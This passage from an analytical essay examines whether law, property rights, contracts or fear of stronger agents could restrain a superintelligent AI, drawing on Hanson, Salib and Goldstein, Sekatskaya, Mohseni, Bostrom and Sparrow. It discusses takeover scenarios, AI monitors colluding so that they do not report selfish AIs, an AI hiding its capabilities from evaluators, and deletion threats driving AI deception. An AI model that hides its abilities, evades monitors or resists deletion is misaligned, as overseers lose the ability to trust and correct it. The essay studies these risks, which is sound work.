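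Flight, taxation and credit can restrain the AI only if it wants what people produce. Thompson says the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the AI nor flee, and that the AI is impatient. But even a patient AI has no reason to preserve people's output if it has no use for their zinc or grain. He briefly considers such an AI and thinks it would have little reason to steal, though it might still harm people as a side effect, for example through pollution. They could pay it to stop, and worse harm would give them a stronger reason to find a way to pay, but they can pay only if they have something the AI wants.

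### The same law for everyone

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that we should care more about whether powerful machines keep the law than about whether they share our values. In a passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among robots far more capable than us to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly want neighbours who will respect their property. If the robots apply to us the same law they use to keep the peace among themselves, we could live comfortably on our "retirement income".

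This could work even if the robots had no use for human labour. They would need secure property to deal with one another, and a robot that robbed a pensioner might weaken the law that protected its own belongings. But that depends on whether other robots saw the robbery as a threat to themselves. Slave-owners had secure property among themselves without extending it to the people they enslaved. Old people's pensions are fairly safe partly because young people expect to grow old. A robot that expects newer models to overtake it has a similar reason to want a rule protecting those who fall behind, but the rule need not cover humans, because the robot does not expect to become one. The masons' insurance fund left out people born disabled for the same reason.

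In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the danger of a war between people and AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours. They argue that, by default, the two sides would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would do better by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, even though the conflict would be very destructive. Hobbes's neighbours face much the same problem, since each has reason to attack first.

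Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for certain harms. In a commentary for LawAI, they point out that the law already gives such rights to corporations and nation-states. They think a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would do little, because it would not by itself give either side a reason to want the other around. Contracts could provide that reason by allowing a long series of small trades, and they argue that the gains from these trades would far exceed the gains from war.

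An AI that can own nothing and make no enforceable agreement has little to lose by attacking. Contracts would give it future trade to lose, and property would give a court something to confiscate, so both would increase the right-hand side of the restraint condition. But an AI could also use its earnings to buy mines, factories and power stations until it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which they say "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted in Mohseni). Their proposal to give AIs contract and property rights may still be valuable for weaker systems, but it was not meant to restrain the strongest agent.

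### A contract with machines

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that threatening to delete or retrain an AI gives it a reason to deceive people and eventually to overpower them. Under her proposed "Synthetic Social Contract", deleting such an AI would be a crime, and the AI would own the computing resources it needs and its *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned. People would extend these rights gradually, as each side proved trustworthy. An AI that no longer feared deletion would have less to gain by attacking first, but people would give up one of their few means of retaliation.

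Sekatskaya considers the objection that the AI might use its new rights to prepare a takeover. Her first reply is that it might value its own concern for people. She imagines a pill that would stop us caring about babies, and thinks that people who care about them would refuse it even for a reward. An AI that could delete its concern for people might refuse to do so for the same reason. That is plausible, but it relies on the AI having interests in the broad sense. For an AI with only narrow interests, the reward would be reason enough to take the pill.

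Her other replies do appeal to narrow self-interest. A war could damage the power stations and chip factories that an AI needs, and she thinks digital minds would depend on human society to keep these running. But she allows that robots might eventually do that work. She also expects that there will be many AIs, and that they would join with people to stop any one of them from taking over. They would have good reason to stop a rival that threatened them too, but much less reason to stop one that robbed only people, and still less if it offered them a share of what it took.

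Mohseni identifies another weakness in relying on AIs to police one another. In his model, the kinds of AI that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose considerate AIs leave people a quarter of the resources and selfish ones leave them nothing. The selfish ones die out only if penalties take more than a quarter of their resources on average. If monitors catch half of them and confiscate 80 per cent of their resources, the average loss is 40 per cent, which is enough. But if the monitors are AIs too, and the selfish ones do not report one another, the chance of getting caught falls as the selfish share grows. Once more than 37.5 per cent of the AIs are selfish, the average loss is under a quarter and the selfish ones take over.

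### Enforcement and early promises

Mohseni replies to all these legal proposals that laws would protect people who had lost all leverage over a strong AI only if someone enforced those laws against it. If the enforcer is another AI, people are safe only if that AI cares about them. If the enforcement is a constraint inside the strong AI itself, their safety depends on how somebody built it. Hobbes's subjects have a similar problem, since nobody can protect them from the sovereign who protects them from one another.

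He therefore thinks people should secure binding commitments while they can still stop the development of stronger AI. Suppose people now get 60 and the AI gets 40. If development continues, there will be 300 to divide, but the AI will be strong enough to leave people only 30. So people will stop development, even though both sides would prefer to continue and have people get 100 and the AI 200. The AI can promise them 100, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong. On Acemoglu and Robinson's account, Europe's rich likewise could not make believable promises to the poor until they gave them the vote.

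A device that held the AI to its promise would solve the problem, but it would have to work even if the AI later outthought whoever enforced it. Mohseni adds that if people wait, the terms will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. A constrained maximiser might keep a fair promise without such a device, but people would need to be able to tell that the AI was one.

They would also need to know when they were about to lose their chance. Mohseni shows that if people would stop an AI they knew to be highly capable, it may have a reason to seem less capable. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to it and evaluators detect concealment three times in ten. It will then hide its abilities whenever it loses less than 70 by doing so. This holds for any AI that values continuing, whether well-meaning or hostile, so catching an AI hiding its abilities would not prove that it meant harm. Mohseni concludes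 that the decision to stop should not depend only on how capable an AI appears.

### Something stronger still

The Melians warned the Athenians that they might need fair treatment themselves one day. A superintelligence that had beaten every rival on Earth might have a similar worry, because it could not rule out something stronger elsewhere.

Bostrom's unfinished draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) suggests that there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host". *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a discussion of the draft, takes the host to consist of advanced civilisations. Bostrom thinks we may have both moral and prudential reason to create a superintelligence that follows these norms and becomes a good cosmic citizen. According to Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host*, the host might influence even distant regions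 through norms, or by modelling how others behave.

Even a very small chance of punishment could matter if the punishment were severe enough. Suppose a strong agent would gain 60 by taking the villagers' land, but would lose a million if a host that disapproved punished it. The agent then has a prudential reason to leave the land alone if the chance of punishment is more than six in 100,000.

But the agent also has to guess what the host wants. A host might punish it for taking the land, or for wasting good land on villagers, and if these are equally likely, the two threats cancel out. The Dissenters could infer from their moral beliefs what God would punish, but a purely self-interested agent has no such beliefs. Bostrom also doesn't say that the host would take humanity's side. He warns that caring only about humans and other creatures on Earth, or insisting that our own norms prevail whatever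 the consequences, could be objectionable and unwise.

The 2026 discussion raises the possibility that the idea is mostly unfalsifiable. It also says that Bostrom's assumptions need better support, including that aliens would be rational and want to expand, and that they and advanced AIs would come to think alike. Even if all these assumptions are true, the host restrains only agents weaker than itself. If the host knows it is the strongest agent, fear of something stronger gives it no reason to be kind to anyone.

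An AI might also behave well because it suspected people were testing it and its apparent power was not real. This suspicion would restrain it only while it could not tell tests from real situations. Sekatskaya describes research by Gurnee and colleagues in which the internal states of advanced Claude models marked test scenarios as "fake" before the models had written anything.

### Agreements made before knowing one's strength

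Uncertainty could also help the weak through an agreement that agents *would have made* before they knew how strong they would be, as behind Rawls's veil. Suppose the strong can take everything, which gives them 100 and the weak nothing, or share, which gives them 90 and the weak 30. Someone with an even chance of being strong or weak would expect 50 under a rule that lets the strong take everything and 60 under one that makes them share, so both parties would choose sharing.

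But Big knows that he is Big, and sharing now leaves him 10 worse off. Like the farmer who never bought hail insurance, he can ask why he should honor an agreement he never made. It is also unclear which imaginary position should count. An AI that imagined not knowing how strong it would be, but knew it was an AI, might agree to protect weaker AIs and nobody else. If it imagined not knowing everything that Rowlands's veil hides, it would want to protect people and hens too. Self-interest gives an agent no reason to choose one of these positions over another, because an agent that already knows it is strong does best by ignoring all of them.

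The argument is better when the ignorance is real. Several AIs of similar strength might not know which of them would win, and each could gain from a binding promise that the winner would spare the losers. People could benefit too if they were among the parties and still had something to bargain with. Keeping the imaginary agreement might also benefit an agent if a host could predict how it would treat the weak and treated it accordingly. But that benefit would come from the host's response, and the agent would not need to imagine being weak.

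### Living at someone else's pleasure

Suppose one of these restraints works and the strong agent treats people well for ever. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks this would still be a disaster, because people would no longer be free. He starts from a 1970 remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that, if we are lucky, computers might "keep us as pets".

Sparrow draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who says that one party *dominates* another if it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices, even if it never does. A dog with a kind owner may have the run of the house, but only as long as the owner allows it. Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks people living with a superintelligence would fail it, because they would have a strong incentive to keep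 the AI happy in case it stopped treating them well.

Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered only in people's interests would still be a dictator, even if its interference did not seem arbitrary. On Pettit's view, power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can contest its decisions effectively. Citizens can argue with a government and, in the last resort, overthrow it. A superintelligence might listen to their arguments, but they could not make it act on them.

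The objection is harder to accept if the AI will certainly never want to harm anyone. It seems odd to call people unfree because of what the AI would do if it had desires it will never have. Sparrow admits that this case pushes ideas about freedom to their limits, but says people would still be subject to the AI's whims, since it could destroy them if it wanted to. In his view, they would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and adds that permanently fixing its motives would be dangerous if it had misunderstood people's interests.

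He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. A starving person might reasonably prefer a kind master to freedom. But he thinks that if there is a real risk of creating a superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to research AI at all, instead of looking for ways to make it friendly.

Some people already depend heavily on another person's goodwill. A severely disabled woman may be unable to resist her carer, yet many people in her position live well. If the carer mistreats her, her sister can complain and a court can replace the carer. But no court could replace an AI that was stronger than everyone else put together.
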